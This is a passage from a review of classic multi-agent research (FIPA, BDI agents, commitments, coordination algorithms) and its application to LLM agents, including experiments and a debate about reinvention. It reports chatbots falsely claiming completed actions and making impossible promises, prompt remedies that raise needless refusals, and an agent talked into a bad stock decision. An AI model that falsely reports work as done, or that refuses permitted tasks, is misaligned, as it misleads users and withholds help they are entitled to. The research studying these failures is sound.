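Even with commitments, the buyer and seller have to agree on what counts as a delivery, and someone has to impose consequences for violations. Singh wanted designers to publish rules for "societies" of agents, in which each role carries its own commitments. A seller might have to honor a quoted price for a set period, or quote the same price to all buyers. Writing such rules takes work, but marketplaces already do much of it for human buyers and sellers.

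### Adoption and decline

JADE, a widely used Java platform for multi-agent systems, supported FIPA's protocols early on. It included a ready-made component for the Contract Net protocol, described in JADE's *ContractNetInitiator*, so programmers only had to write what their agent should do at each stage. In 2005, the IEEE Computer Society absorbed FIPA, according to Agent Communications Vault's *FIPA-ACL Specifications*.

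PosoMAS's *Concept*, an entry in a guide to building multi-agent systems, notes that several platforms supported FIPA's syntax from the start but left developers to define the semantics. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, reports that the standard meanings of fixed message types such as FIPA's were rarely adequate for real applications, so developers added their own and didn't document them. Two agents could then exchange valid messages and still misunderstand each other, which was the problem FIPA had set out to solve.

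Chopra, Christie and Singh call FIPA's approach "long outdated". They add that it provides only a few protocols and no formal model that developers could use to check them for errors. They are promoting a replacement, so they aren't neutral, but FIPA's admission about testing supports their main complaint. Lack of demand probably also contributed to the decline. Few companies had agents that needed to negotiate with unfamiliar agents, and a programmer who wanted to connect two known systems could read the documentation and write the connection by hand.

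The replacement specifies what information an agent needs before it can send each message. In a simple purchase, the buyer must first send a request. Payment and shipment can then happen in either order, or at the same time. Software attached to each agent works out which messages the agent may currently send, and the agent's own code chooses among them and fills in the details. Developers can also check a protocol before they build any agents. In a deliberately faulty version of the purchase protocol, the checking tool found that the buyer and the seller could both set "paid", and that the purchase could never be completed. An LLM could choose the messages instead, and the software would still block any that broke the protocol.

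### What MCP and A2A standardize

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, connects agents to each other. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes A2A's two main elements as Agent Cards, which advertise what an agent can do, and a structured life cycle for delegated tasks.

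| | FIPA | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects | Agents to agents | Models to tools and data | Agents to agents |
| Kind of act | One of 22 labels | Fixed operations, such as listing or calling a tool | No label for requests, questions or promises within a message |
| Content | Formal language and shared vocabulary | Structured arguments, with the tool's purpose in free text | Free text, files or structured data |
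| Finding a partner | Directory of registered agents | List of tools from each server | Agent Cards |
| Progress | Set by the chosen protocol | Result or error for each call | Task states, such as working, completed or failed |

MCP's format lets a harness reject a tool call with a missing argument, but it can't guarantee that the tool matches its description, because the description is free text that the model has to interpret.

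A2A leaves more to interpretation. If an agent writes "You'll have the report by Friday", the protocol can record that the task is in progress, but the promise and its deadline appear only in the message text. Both agents can see the task's state, though, and it doesn't depend on what either of them believes. A2A's designers have thus rediscovered part of Singh's alternative to FIPA, but not all of it, because a task state doesn't record what the agent owes or by when.

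*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine actively maintained open-source protocols. All the agent-to-agent protocols among them keep track of a session and allow more than one form of content. Most of the nine support several predefined formats, and two let agents negotiate a format at runtime. Such negotiation would have been very hard for FIPA agents, which could only use vocabularies their programmers had built in.

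Negotiating a format is one answer to a trade-off that Sander and colleagues take from the designers of the Agora protocol. A protocol can't be fully versatile, efficient and easy for any agent to adopt at the same time. Plain language is versatile and easy for LLM agents to adopt, but every message requires a call to a model. A formal language takes little computation to process, but somebody has to teach it to every agent. Sander and colleagues expect several protocols to coexist in layers, and they list privacy and policy enforcement among the remaining gaps.

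### Is natural language too ambiguous?

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that natural language is a poor protocol because it is ambiguous and expensive. Its example is the sentence "a car is coming", which could be information, a warning or an order. The paper recommends structured formats for routine exchanges, and languages such as KQML and FIPA's for stating beliefs, commitments and requests. It also argues more broadly that builders of LLM systems neglect older research.

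*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that vague wording leads agents into mistakes, and that these mistakes spread from one agent to another through further messages.

"A car is coming" doesn't make clear what kind of act the message is, which a FIPA label would specify. The content can also be ambiguous, such as which car and which road. FIPA addressed this with a formal vocabulary that both agents had to know in advance. A FIPA agent could only reply "not-understood" to an unfamiliar vocabulary, whereas an LLM agent can usually work out that "ship date" and "dispatch day" mean the same thing, or ask. LLM agents therefore largely don't need a shared formal vocabulary to communicate, but one is still useful where a small difference matters, such as whether a price includes tax.

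The evidence that labels improve LLM teamwork is weak. La Malfa and colleagues don't test their recommendation in an experiment. CooperBench's coding team did no worse without its formal request and reply messages, and a label wouldn't have made those agents keep their promises. KQML's history suggests that developers will use "tell" for everything if nothing depends on the label.

The argument about expense is stronger, but the remedies so far are limited. La Malfa and colleagues cite one method that cut token use by 28–73% and another that cut prompts by an average of 22%. Both need tuning that doesn't carry over to new tasks.

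A message label is useful when the harness acts on it. Agents can discuss a design in plain English, but a message that commits an agent to do something needs a label so that the harness can record the obligation and later check whether it was met. Builders could therefore drop most of FIPA's 22 message types and label only the few that change what an agent is obliged or allowed to do, such as promises, acceptances, releases and permissions.

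### Promises that a chatbot can't keep

A chatbot without a scheduler can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow", because it won't run again until the user writes. FIPA's definitions depend on whether the chatbot sincerely intended to send the reminder, which there is no hope of determining. *Empty Commitments* instead compares the promise with the chatbot's tools and settings, so software can catch the problem before the user sees the reply. A promise can fail because the agent lacks the necessary tool, won't be running at the right time, or has promised something on behalf of a person it can't contact.

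The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for things like giving a reminder, watching for an event, arranging a call or remembering an allergy. They tested the requests in five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock, and basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. A reply counted as a failure if it made an impossible promise, falsely claimed to have done something, or promised something possible without calling the tool for it.

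With no tools and no information about their limits, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made impossible promises or false claims, such as "Done! I've set a reminder", in 45.9% of replies. Most of these failures were impossible promises (37.2% of all replies). The failure rate ranged from about 35% for Qwen3.5 to 60% for Ministral 3. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4% of replies and usually told users that it couldn't do what they asked.

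The researchers tried three remedies on the open models. One adds a few facts to the prompt, such as that the agent can't act between messages. Another, called a capability card, also gives orders: call the right tool now, or say plainly that you can't help. The third checks each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The rates after each remedy, calculated from the reported changes, are:

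| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Increase in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts in the prompt | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

Adding facts adds almost no overhead, but it only helps when the agent can't do what the user wants. The card works much better without tools, but with a scheduler it makes models refuse to set reminders that they could have set. Rewriting scored best, but it requires an extra check on every reply and increased needless refusals by 5.0 points in the setup with a memory. Its scores are also somewhat inflated because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results.

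None of the remedies reliably makes a model use its scheduler. A rewritten reply stops the user from counting on a reminder that will never come, but the user still doesn't get one. To provide the reminder, the harness could turn the promise into a tool call, or prompt the model to make the call before the reply is sent.

The 45.9% figure probably overstates how often users would encounter the problem. The checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered acceptable, and the researchers calculate that the true rate could be as low as 31.5%. The rate also depends on the requests used, about half of which came from hand-written templates. Across two chatbot roles, the template requests produced failures in 51.7% of replies, compared with 26.2% for requests based on real voice commands. The comparison with the frontier model is also imperfect, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all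 the replies, including its own.

*Empty Commitments* cites Singh directly, so it clearly puts an old theory to new use. But it covers only the first stage of a commitment. Its checker confirms that an agent called a suitable tool but doesn't compare the details of the call with the promise, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass. A harness could track the later stages by storing each promise with its creditor, action and deadline.

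## Experiments that put older methods inside LLM agents

Running the same model with and without an older method is the most direct way to test whether the method helps LLM agents. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with algorithms designed for teams without a central controller. They gave teams of LLM agents anything from a plain description of a problem to a complete algorithm, and measured how well each team solved the problem.

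### A coordination problem for three agents

Many of the older algorithms solve distributed constraint optimization problems (DCOPs). In a DCOP, each agent controls one or more variables, and the agents' choices together determine the cost of every constraint they share. If each agent has one variable and each constraint links two agents, the team tries to minimize

total cost = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

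where *x*ᵢ is the value that agent *i* chooses and *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of its constraint with agent *j*.

In an invented example, agents A, B and C each book a shared machine for 9:00 or 10:00. The penalty for a clash is 5 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. Two of them have to clash, so the best result is for A and C to share an hour. Suppose A commits to 9:00, and C then takes 10:00 to avoid A. Each choice looks sensible, but B now has to clash with one of them, and its best option is to join C, for a penalty of 3. The team can reach the better result only if C undoes its choice. With a third slot at 11:00, the problem would be easy, because every agent could find a free hour by checking with the others.

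Rachmut and colleagues tested three graph problems of this general type. In graph coloring, each agent picks a color that none of its neighbors has. In matching, agents pair off with neighbors. In vertex cover, the team selects agents so that every link has a selected agent on at least one end. Each problem had an easy version, which agents can solve with local information, and a hard version, which requires coordination across the whole network. For example, the hard version of coloring allows only three colors, and the hard version of matching requires as many pairs as possible.

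### From a plain description to a full algorithm

The guidance came from two algorithms. In the priority heuristic, an agent decides once its higher-priority neighbors have decided. This is fast, but it can lock in a poor result, as when C avoided A. Distributed depth-first search takes the agents in order and undoes choices that lead to conflicts. It finds the best solution given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

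All the LLM agents received a description of the problem. Some teams received nothing else, and the others also received one of the following:

- function descriptions, which explain in English what each helper step should do, such as how to propose a color;
- function pseudocode, which spells out those steps but not how to combine them;
- main pseudocode, which gives the overall procedure without the helper steps;
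- full pseudocode, which gives everything.

For comparison, the researchers also ran each algorithm as ordinary code, with no language model. Teams of 16 agents worked on 15 networks, with the same number of message rounds at every level of guidance. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini did best. The table gives Gemini's average error on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is perfect. In easy coloring, one clash scores 0.69 and three clashes score 2.30.

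| Problem and algorithm | No guidance | Function descriptions | Function pseudocode | Main pseudocode | Full pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy coloring, priority | 1.99 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Easy matching, priority | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.85 | 2.61 |
| Easy cover, priority | 2.74 | 2.21 | 3.03 | 2.34 | 3.48 |
| Hard coloring, priority | 2.35 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 2.49 | 1.89 |
| Hard matching, priority | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.37 | 1.85 |
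| Hard cover, priority | 2.90 | 2.35 | 3.29 | 2.83 | 3.68 |
| Hard coloring, search | 2.35 | 3.15 | 2.02 | 3.47 | 2.38 |
| Hard matching, search | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.96 | 1.72 | 2.37 |
| Hard cover, search | 2.90 | 4.23 | 2.77 | 3.97 | 1.54 |

Guidance lowered the error in 19 of 36 comparisons and raised it in 17. Function descriptions helped in seven of nine rows, and full pseudocode helped in only three. Main pseudocode also beat no guidance in just three rows, although Rachmut and colleagues conclude that partial pseudocode consistently does so. Many of the differences are too small to establish with 15 networks. The benefit was clearest in easy coloring, where every form of guidance helped. Any guidance generally lowered Llama's errors but hardly changed Qwen's.

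Ordinary code solved every easy problem without error. Some Gemini teams beat the depth-first search code on hard problems, but only because the search ran out of message rounds. If a problem is already in formal terms, a developer should therefore run the algorithm instead of describing it to a model. A language model is more useful when the problem arrives as a conversation about who can use the machine and when. Rachmut and colleagues describe earlier work on "VL-DCOPs" that includes an arrangement in which a model turns people's instructions into constraints and a conventional solver makes the decisions.

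The researchers present their levels of guidance as a form of adjustable autonomy and cite the Electric Elves' transfer-of-control strategies. The resemblance is loose, because each team kept the same guidance throughout a run and never handed a decision to anyone else.

### Joining a language model to a BDI agent

Several groups have combined a language model with a BDI interpreter or another formal component. Their systems differ in which part makes the decisions. Most of the groups have published demonstrations rather than comparisons.

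*Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents ChatBDI, which lets people talk to existing BDI agents and uses the language model only to translate. When a user types a sentence, ChatBDI finds the closest match among the expressions that the agent's program uses. A model then classifies the sentence as a statement, a question or a request, and fills in the details to produce a KQML message. The BDI agent decides what to do, and the model turns the agent's reply into English.

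Gatti and colleagues connected ChatBDI to two programs written by others, with only minor technical changes. One controls a household robot that fetches its owner beer, within limits. The other runs an auction, in which a person typed bids against software agents and won. The demonstrations show that a BDI program can be given a conversational interface without being rewritten. They don't test whether the combination makes better decisions than a language model or a BDI agent alone.

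*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* also uses the model only for translation. In its single test scenario, a production agent plans a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that will take a plant's electrical load to about 92% of its peak. An energy agent's goal is to keep the load below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. Claude Opus 4.8 translates both statements into a fixed vocabulary of goals and constraints, and ordinary Python code finds the conflict before the batch starts. The software then suggests waiting until 17:00 or reducing the batch's demand. This is a good division of labor, but one scenario can't show how often the model would translate a goal correctly.

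Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) give the model a larger role. In their prototype, it generates new plans for a BDI agent while the agent runs. They assessed the quality of plans from several models, which tests how well the models plan but not how much the BDI part helps.

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024) ran a controlled comparison in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*. Their agent, NatBDI, carries out elementary science tasks in a text-based world. People write its plans in structured English. Each plan has a goal, conditions for use and a list of steps. A small language model checks whether the agent's observations support those conditions. If no plan fits, a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) chooses the next action.

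| Task | Hand-written plans | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a non-living thing | 0 | 0.66 |
| | 15 | 0.84 |
| | 30 | 0.98 |
| Melt a substance | 0 | 0.03 |
| | 7 | 0.36 |
| | 13 | 0.67 |

The plans greatly improved results, but the baseline was the trained policy, which almost always failed at melting. A current LLM agent would gain less from such a plan because its model has already learned that a stove melts ice. The experiment is strong evidence that written knowledge can help a weak learner succeed, but it provides little evidence about what a BDI interpreter adds to a capable model.

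### Plans and commitments in controlled tests

*DCAS* (2026) reports a test of written plans with two fine-tuned coding models, each in two harnesses. Asking the model to write a plan first raised its score by only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points in all four cases. The choice of harness mattered far more. Without a plan, one of the models scored 50.8% in one harness and 26.2% in the other. *DCAS* also cites a study of 16,991 agent runs in which the quality of the plan and how closely the agent followed it were the main factors in success. That study doesn't establish that the plans caused the success, since easy tasks are also easier to plan for.

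There is less evidence about when an LLM agent should change its plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) connects the question to the research on bold and cautious agents. It cites a comparison of three ways to revise a plan after disruptions. No fixed strategy was always best, which matches the pattern in Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld agents.

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of commitments, and it draws explicitly on joint intentions, SharedPlans, STEAM and Singh's social commitments. Two agents in the video game Minecraft have to fill an order for a crafting table. Agent A sees the order, but only agent B knows which of them has to do the crafting. A should hand over planks if B has to craft the table, or the finished table if A has to craft it.

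In GenCoord, an agent's message lists the steps it will take and the steps it wants its partner to take. If the two agents' steps fit together, the software records a commitment from each. The sender must deliver the goods, and the receiver must do the remaining work once the software has confirmed that the goods arrived. The software then checks the result in the game world. GenCoord therefore covers more stages of a promise than the checker for chatbot promises does.

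Zhu and colleagues compared GenCoord with ordinary dialogue, using the same DeepSeek model for both. GenCoord succeeded in all 768 trials and dialogue in 766, so the format made no meaningful difference to success. But dialogue used 2.8 times as many output tokens, and its agents took 6.2 seconds on average to reach an agreement, compared with 4.3 seconds for GenCoord. The dialogue agents also had to submit structured proposals and acceptances, so the experiment doesn't test what would happen with no commitments at all.

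The saving came from short messages rather than from structure itself. With a small model that the researchers trained, GenCoord's compact notation took 79 output tokens per task. The same information in JSON, a common structured format, took 268, about as many as free-form messages (266). Builders who adopt a structured format to save money may therefore save nothing if its messages are long.

In another test, trained agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded in 98.1% of trials on unfamiliar types of task, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed to one step at a time. These bolder agents also made about a third fewer decisions. However, nothing in the test worlds changed unexpectedly, so committing to several steps never put them at a disadvantage. The two versions were also trained separately, which may account for part of the difference.

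### Predicting what a teammate will do

STEAM's pilots kept a model of their team, and Kaminka and Tambe had them infer each other's plans. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested related abilities in LLM agents. One agent controls a robot and another controls a simulated human, and they do household chores together without exchanging messages. The researchers switched three additions on and off in every combination, with four models and 1,000 tasks:

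- each agent can see what its partner is doing when they are in the same room;
- agents in the same room share what they know about where objects are;
- each agent predicts its partner's next action before choosing its own.

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model. Sharing knowledge of objects cut the time needed by up to 25% but barely changed the success rate. Predicting the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The predictions were often poor. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time. The prediction prompt also described all the actions open to the partner, and this extra text may have caused some of the drop in success.

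This result is evidence against asking a model to guess a teammate's next move, but not against Kaminka and Tambe's method, which detected disagreements instead. The practical lesson for builders is to have the harness show each agent what the others are doing.

Kostka and Chudziak (2026) got mixed results in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Three agents supplied food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. Depending on the condition, agents wrote down what they expected the others to do, wrote down their own beliefs, which a logic solver checked for contradictions, or did both. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with these additions. Llama 3.1 8B improved when it only considered its teammates, then got worse when it also had to state its own beliefs. GPT-4o did well in every condition. The researchers ran no significance tests,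 so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Do stronger models still benefit?

GPT-4o's results suggest that a capable model may not need this kind of help, at least on an easy task. One possible reason, proposed in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), is that stronger models increasingly work out useful procedures for themselves. The paper's evidence, from agents on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, is only suggestive because every version in the earlier studies kept some code written for that benchmark. The small advantage that AECP gave Claude Opus 4.8 over a single agent also fits this pattern.

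Other results don't fit it. Gemini was the strongest model in Rachmut and colleagues' study and gained a great deal from guidance on easy coloring problems, while the much weaker Qwen gained almost nothing. A model has to be good enough to use advice, but once it can solve the problem alone, advice can't improve its results. Guidance may therefore help most on tasks between those two points, and these tasks would get harder as models improve. Nearly all these experiments used small or older models, so they can't establish which tasks those are for the best models of late 2026.

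Checks outside the model are less likely to lose their value as models improve. Even a more capable agent can't tell by reasoning alone whether its partner really delivered the planks, and GenCoord's inventory check provides that information.

### The labor of encoding knowledge

People had to supply nearly all the knowledge in the older systems. Bădică and colleagues trace this problem to the expert systems of the 1980s. A specialist called a knowledge engineer questioned experts and wrote their answers as "if-then" rules, from which a program drew conclusions. The program couldn't usefully answer questions the rules didn't cover, so the engineer had to return to the experts for more rules. The engineer also had to repeat much of this work for each new subject and each change in an existing one.

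Language models reduce this work, but much of it can remain in the hybrids. NatBDI's developers could write plans in English instead of a programming language, which makes the job accessible to more people. They still had to anticipate the situations the agent would face, and their 13 plans for melting did not cover a broken stove, for example. Unlike some earlier chatbots, ChatBDI does not need sample sentences for each subject, but it takes its vocabulary from agents that somebody has already programmed. An engineer who installs the industrial system has to add the plant's own terms to its vocabulary.

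Having the model write the formal plan would save more labor. In one GenCoord test, a program supplied correct, complete instructions, and the receiving agents carried them out in all 456 cases. When the small trained model had to write comparable instructions itself, only 43.1% were complete. A much larger model would probably do better, but the gap shows that carrying out a formal plan is easier than writing one.

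None of this evidence measures labor directly. In a fair test, developers would build the same agent with and without a language model and count the hours they spent, including time spent finding and correcting mistakes. Until then, the best-supported conclusion is that models supply general knowledge with little human effort, while people still have to supply local facts, choose the formal vocabulary and check the result.

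### Errors between text and formal structure

In return for this saving, hybrids acquire a problem that hand-coded systems didn't have, because a model now has to translate between ordinary language and formal structure. Gatti and colleagues measured how well small, locally run models do this in ten subject areas, from cooking to banking:

| Step | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Find the closest expression the agent knows | 82.9% |
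| Identify the type of message | 63.6% |
| Produce exactly the right content | 25.2% |
| Get both the type and the content right | 17.5% |

The best models did better, scoring over 90% on the type of message and 45% on its content. Some mistakes were trivial, such as a wrong capital letter, and ordinary code could repair them. Others changed the meaning. For example, a sentence that begins "Tell me" is usually a question, but a model may label it as a statement because KQML's label for statements is "tell".

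A mistranslation can be hard to notice because everything after it works correctly. If a model recorded the energy agent's limit as an average over the afternoon, the Python code could approve the batch without making an arithmetic error. Similarly, Kostka and Chudziak's solver can reject beliefs that contradict each other, but it will accept a false belief that is consistent with the rest.

GenCoord measured this kind of failure. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately gave agents misleading replies about who should do the crafting. The agents made 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, yet completed none of the 480 tasks as specified. In another, agents had to work out the assignment from a written description. Of the 2,198 failures after agents had made a commitment, 2,181 came from faithfully carrying out the wrong assignment.

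Models translate far more reliably when they choose from a short list than when they compose formal statements freely. DeepSeek was right 99.97% of the time when asked which of two assignments a description meant, and the small trained model was right 95.94% of the time. A harness can therefore offer the model a few complete options. It can also leave a sentence untranslated, as ChatBDI does when no known expression is close enough to what the user wrote.

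A person should see the translation of any important rule before it takes effect. The industrial system's developers plan to add this step. Ordinary code should generate the text that the person reads, such as "total load below 80% at every moment from 13:00 to 17:00". If the model that translated the rule also explains it, the explanation may just repeat what the user said and hide a mistake in the translation.

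## The dispute over whether builders are reinventing old research

Several veterans of the older agent research complain that most builders of LLM agents have not read it and are wasting time on problems others worked through decades ago. The people who put BDI interpreters and old coordination algorithms inside LLM agents usually have read it.

### Several versions of the charge

Botti objects mainly to the new names. The word "agentic" comes from psychology, where Albert Bandura used it in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally. Companies now use "agentic AI" for systems that pursue goals with little supervision. IBM's example is a house where one system coordinates agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Researchers in the 1990s would have called this a multi-agent system. Botti thinks the new label keeps newcomers from finding the existing literature, confuses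 conversations between engineers and academics, and makes old capabilities look new.

La Malfa and colleagues, whose position paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, make four technical criticisms:

- developers train language models alone, to answer users, so the models never learn to cooperate or compete with other agents;
- test environments assume that every agent is a language model that communicates in text;
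- agents mostly take turns or run in parallel, and few systems are asynchronous, with agents that act and receive messages at any time;
- researchers report surprising group behavior without defining or measuring it.

Asynchrony matters when, for instance, an agent receives new data before it has finished with the last batch. Standard solutions are to store the data or tell the sender to wait.

Dignum and Dignum want agents to have explicit models of their own goals and of the institutions they work in. They list ten concepts from the older research. They judge that current agents lack or rarely use six, including norms, negotiation and reputation, and use the other four only superficially. In one of their examples, a person who hopes to avoid a visitor has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should look up the time, but an LLM agent might ask the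 visitor instead and mention who wanted to know. Older message formats could distinguish a request to look up the time from a request to ask the visitor. Institutions also define what a role includes. For example, an employer can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to the employer's home.

Robohub's *AIhub coffee corner* (2025) records a discussion among five AI researchers. Sarit Kraus, who helped develop SharedPlans, says that a recent paper reinvented the Contract Net, with LLMs passing tasks to each other and signing contracts. She had only heard about the paper and doesn't name it. Michael Littman describes Claudius, a version of Claude that ran a small shop and that somebody talked into stocking tungsten cubes. Anthropic considered such problems fixable, but the proposed fixes sounded to Littman like everything the agents community had been trying to solve for decades.

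The critics disagree about what the builders have made. Botti says that LLM agents are intelligent agents under another name, while La Malfa and colleagues say that many LLM systems lack the autonomy and social interaction of a real multi-agent system. Tom Dietterich, in the same discussion as Kraus, says that engineers split a job into several model calls because a single model performs poorly when given too much text, and that the result is an ordinary computer program. The old results should apply directly if Botti is right, but if Dietterich is, builders are using the name of multi-agent research and often don't need its methods.

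Wooldridge, one of La Malfa's coauthors, was more welcoming in his keynote at the 2026 conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), the older community's main meeting. In the abstract, he describes agentic AI as heavily hyped but credits LLMs with giving "new life to our old dream", and he asks what lessons three decades of research offer.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) make the most serious accusation in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, attributing recent security incidents partly to the LLM community's failure to consult the older literature. They cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but don't identify an older method that would have prevented it. The security argument is the weakest part of their case, since containing an agent is largely a matter of ordinary computer security. They give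 better practical advice, which is that harnesses should record who is responsible for what, so that a failure leads to renewed coordination and not just another call to the model.

### What the critics counted

La Malfa and colleagues support three of their criticisms with surveys of the literature:

| Subject | Papers examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments | 112 benchmark and evaluation papers from one online list | Most environments are deterministic and represented as text |
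| Asynchrony | Total not stated | 22 works model or discuss it |
| Emergent group behavior | More than 60 | Only a few define clear measures |

La Malfa and colleagues compare the 22 papers that deal with asynchrony to a list of more than 1,400. They don't say that they checked every paper on that list, so this doesn't show that less than 2% of the field deals with asynchrony. The 22 also include AutoGen, a framework that other developers build on, so one paper can represent many systems. La Malfa and colleagues reply that AutoGen's developers have to program each asynchronous call themselves, which makes bugs more likely.

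None of these surveys measures whether builders neglect older research, because a paper could ignore asynchrony and still cite Wooldridge often. La Malfa and colleagues claim that large companies' frameworks cite only machine-learning research, and they point to three documents as evidence, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Broader studies show that AI researchers increasingly cite recent work. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, analyzed about 240 million papers from 20 fields. In natural language processing, the field that produced language models, the age of cited work had fallen 12.8% from its peak. In machine learning, it had fallen 5.5%. They found that growth in the number of papers doesn't directly explain the trend. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 preprints. In the AI subfields, the average age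 of references fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute the drop to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge rather than to a bias against old work.

The average age of cited works can fall even when researchers keep citing all the old ones. Suppose a typical paper cites ten works that are 20 years old and ten that are 2 years old, for an average of 11 years. Adding 20 more 2-year-old works lowers the average to 6.5 years.

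*Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) explains why this neglect is hard to measure. It defines "citational amnesia" as not citing enough relevant, good work from the past, and only experts can judge what is enough, relevant or good. The citation studies end in 2022 and 2023, before most work on LLM agents, and their figures cover whole fields. A direct test would have experts pick the older results relevant to a sample of LLM-agent papers, then check whether each paper cites them and whether its system uses them.

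### Citing an idea and using it

Some LLM researchers cite the older work prominently, especially Horvitz's. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls mixed-initiative interaction the closest earlier formulation of the interruption problem and builds on it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) cites Horvitz and evaluates how agents use a limited budget of the user's attention on each task. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a fourth option, offering help that the user can reject, to Horvitz's three of acting, asking and staying silent. It also rules out any outside action without authorization, however large the expected benefit, just as the Electric Elves gave priority to their users' constraints.

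*Empty Commitments* cites Cohen and Levesque, and so do Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also cite recent AAMAS papers on commitments, so they know more of the older community's work than just its classics.

A citation doesn't establish that a system uses the cited idea. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) cites the Elves paper by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, but that alone is no evidence of a transfer-of-control strategy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) explicitly keeps the classical terms as labels for components but not the theorems behind them, because researchers can measure only how an LLM agent behaves while it runs. Conversely, OpenAI's Custom Rules work much like the Elves' constraints, but product announcements seldom list references, so outsiders can't tell whether the designers knew the earlier system.

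*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a case in which builders used an old idea and still had a problem to solve. Their assistant, Gumbo, watches what people do on their computers and applies Horvitz's calculation to decide when to offer a suggestion. Too many suggestions still got through, because the calculation treats each action separately, while a suggestion is worth less to a user who has just received several others. This problem rarely arose in LookOut, since it reacted to one email at a time. Gumbo's builders added a limit of one suggestion per minute.

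One study examines how widely designers have adopted Horvitz's principles, though it covers software that helps people analyze data through interactive charts, not LLM agents. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that designers had adopted only a narrow subset of the principles, partly because of technical obstacles. So even designers who consider their systems mixed-initiative may use only part of the theory.

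### The case for the builders

Builders had some reason to look beyond the older research, because few of its methods were used outside the laboratory. MAPGEN, which NASA used for years, is an exception. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* that software agents for the web mostly stayed in prototypes and closed systems. They blame the agents rather than the network, arguing that individual agents couldn't reason well enough to be useful, so people had little reason to adopt elaborate standards for connecting them.

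In *Agents have come a long way…*, Vizzari, who belongs to the older community, similarly admits with regret that agent research has had less impact than other parts of AI. He concedes that James Hendler had a point in his editorial "Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?", and he detects resentment, and perhaps envy, in some of the complaints about LLMs. But he also compares current developers to punk rockers whose slogan is "no past" instead of "no future", and thinks that academics who ignore the earlier work are plainly wrong.

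Other fields are making similar claims. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a manifesto from researchers who study how to combine online services, declares that their community has spent 25 years on precisely the problems agentic AI must now solve, and should therefore lead. Such claims may be true, but the wish for recognition behind them is a good reason to ask for a specific result that a builder could use.

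Builders often argue that LLMs have overtaken the old designs. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025), which describes an agent that operates phone and computer screens, credits early AI with many of the core concepts but says predefined rules severely limited the classic agents. It treats LLM reasoning as an entirely new paradigm. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, similarly says that older agents were confined to closed environments, whereas LLM agents can often handle new ones without further training.

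This fits a wider pattern. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten hand-built knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Botti himself grants that a model that can break down an arbitrary instruction is a leap beyond an agent with a fixed library of plans. The pattern is a strong reason not to write down by hand what a model can learn, but a weaker reason not to record what a particular user has permitted, since general training cannot reveal that.

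The critics may also overstate how much the older research solved. Botti claims only that researchers had "partially solved" the problems of coordinating agents by 2010. Tambe's article on STEAM, for example, gives builders a sound rule for sending messages, but they still have to find the numbers to put into it. Littman's remark about Claudius also supports the builders, because if the agents community has been trying to solve these problems for decades, the older research doesn't contain a finished solution.

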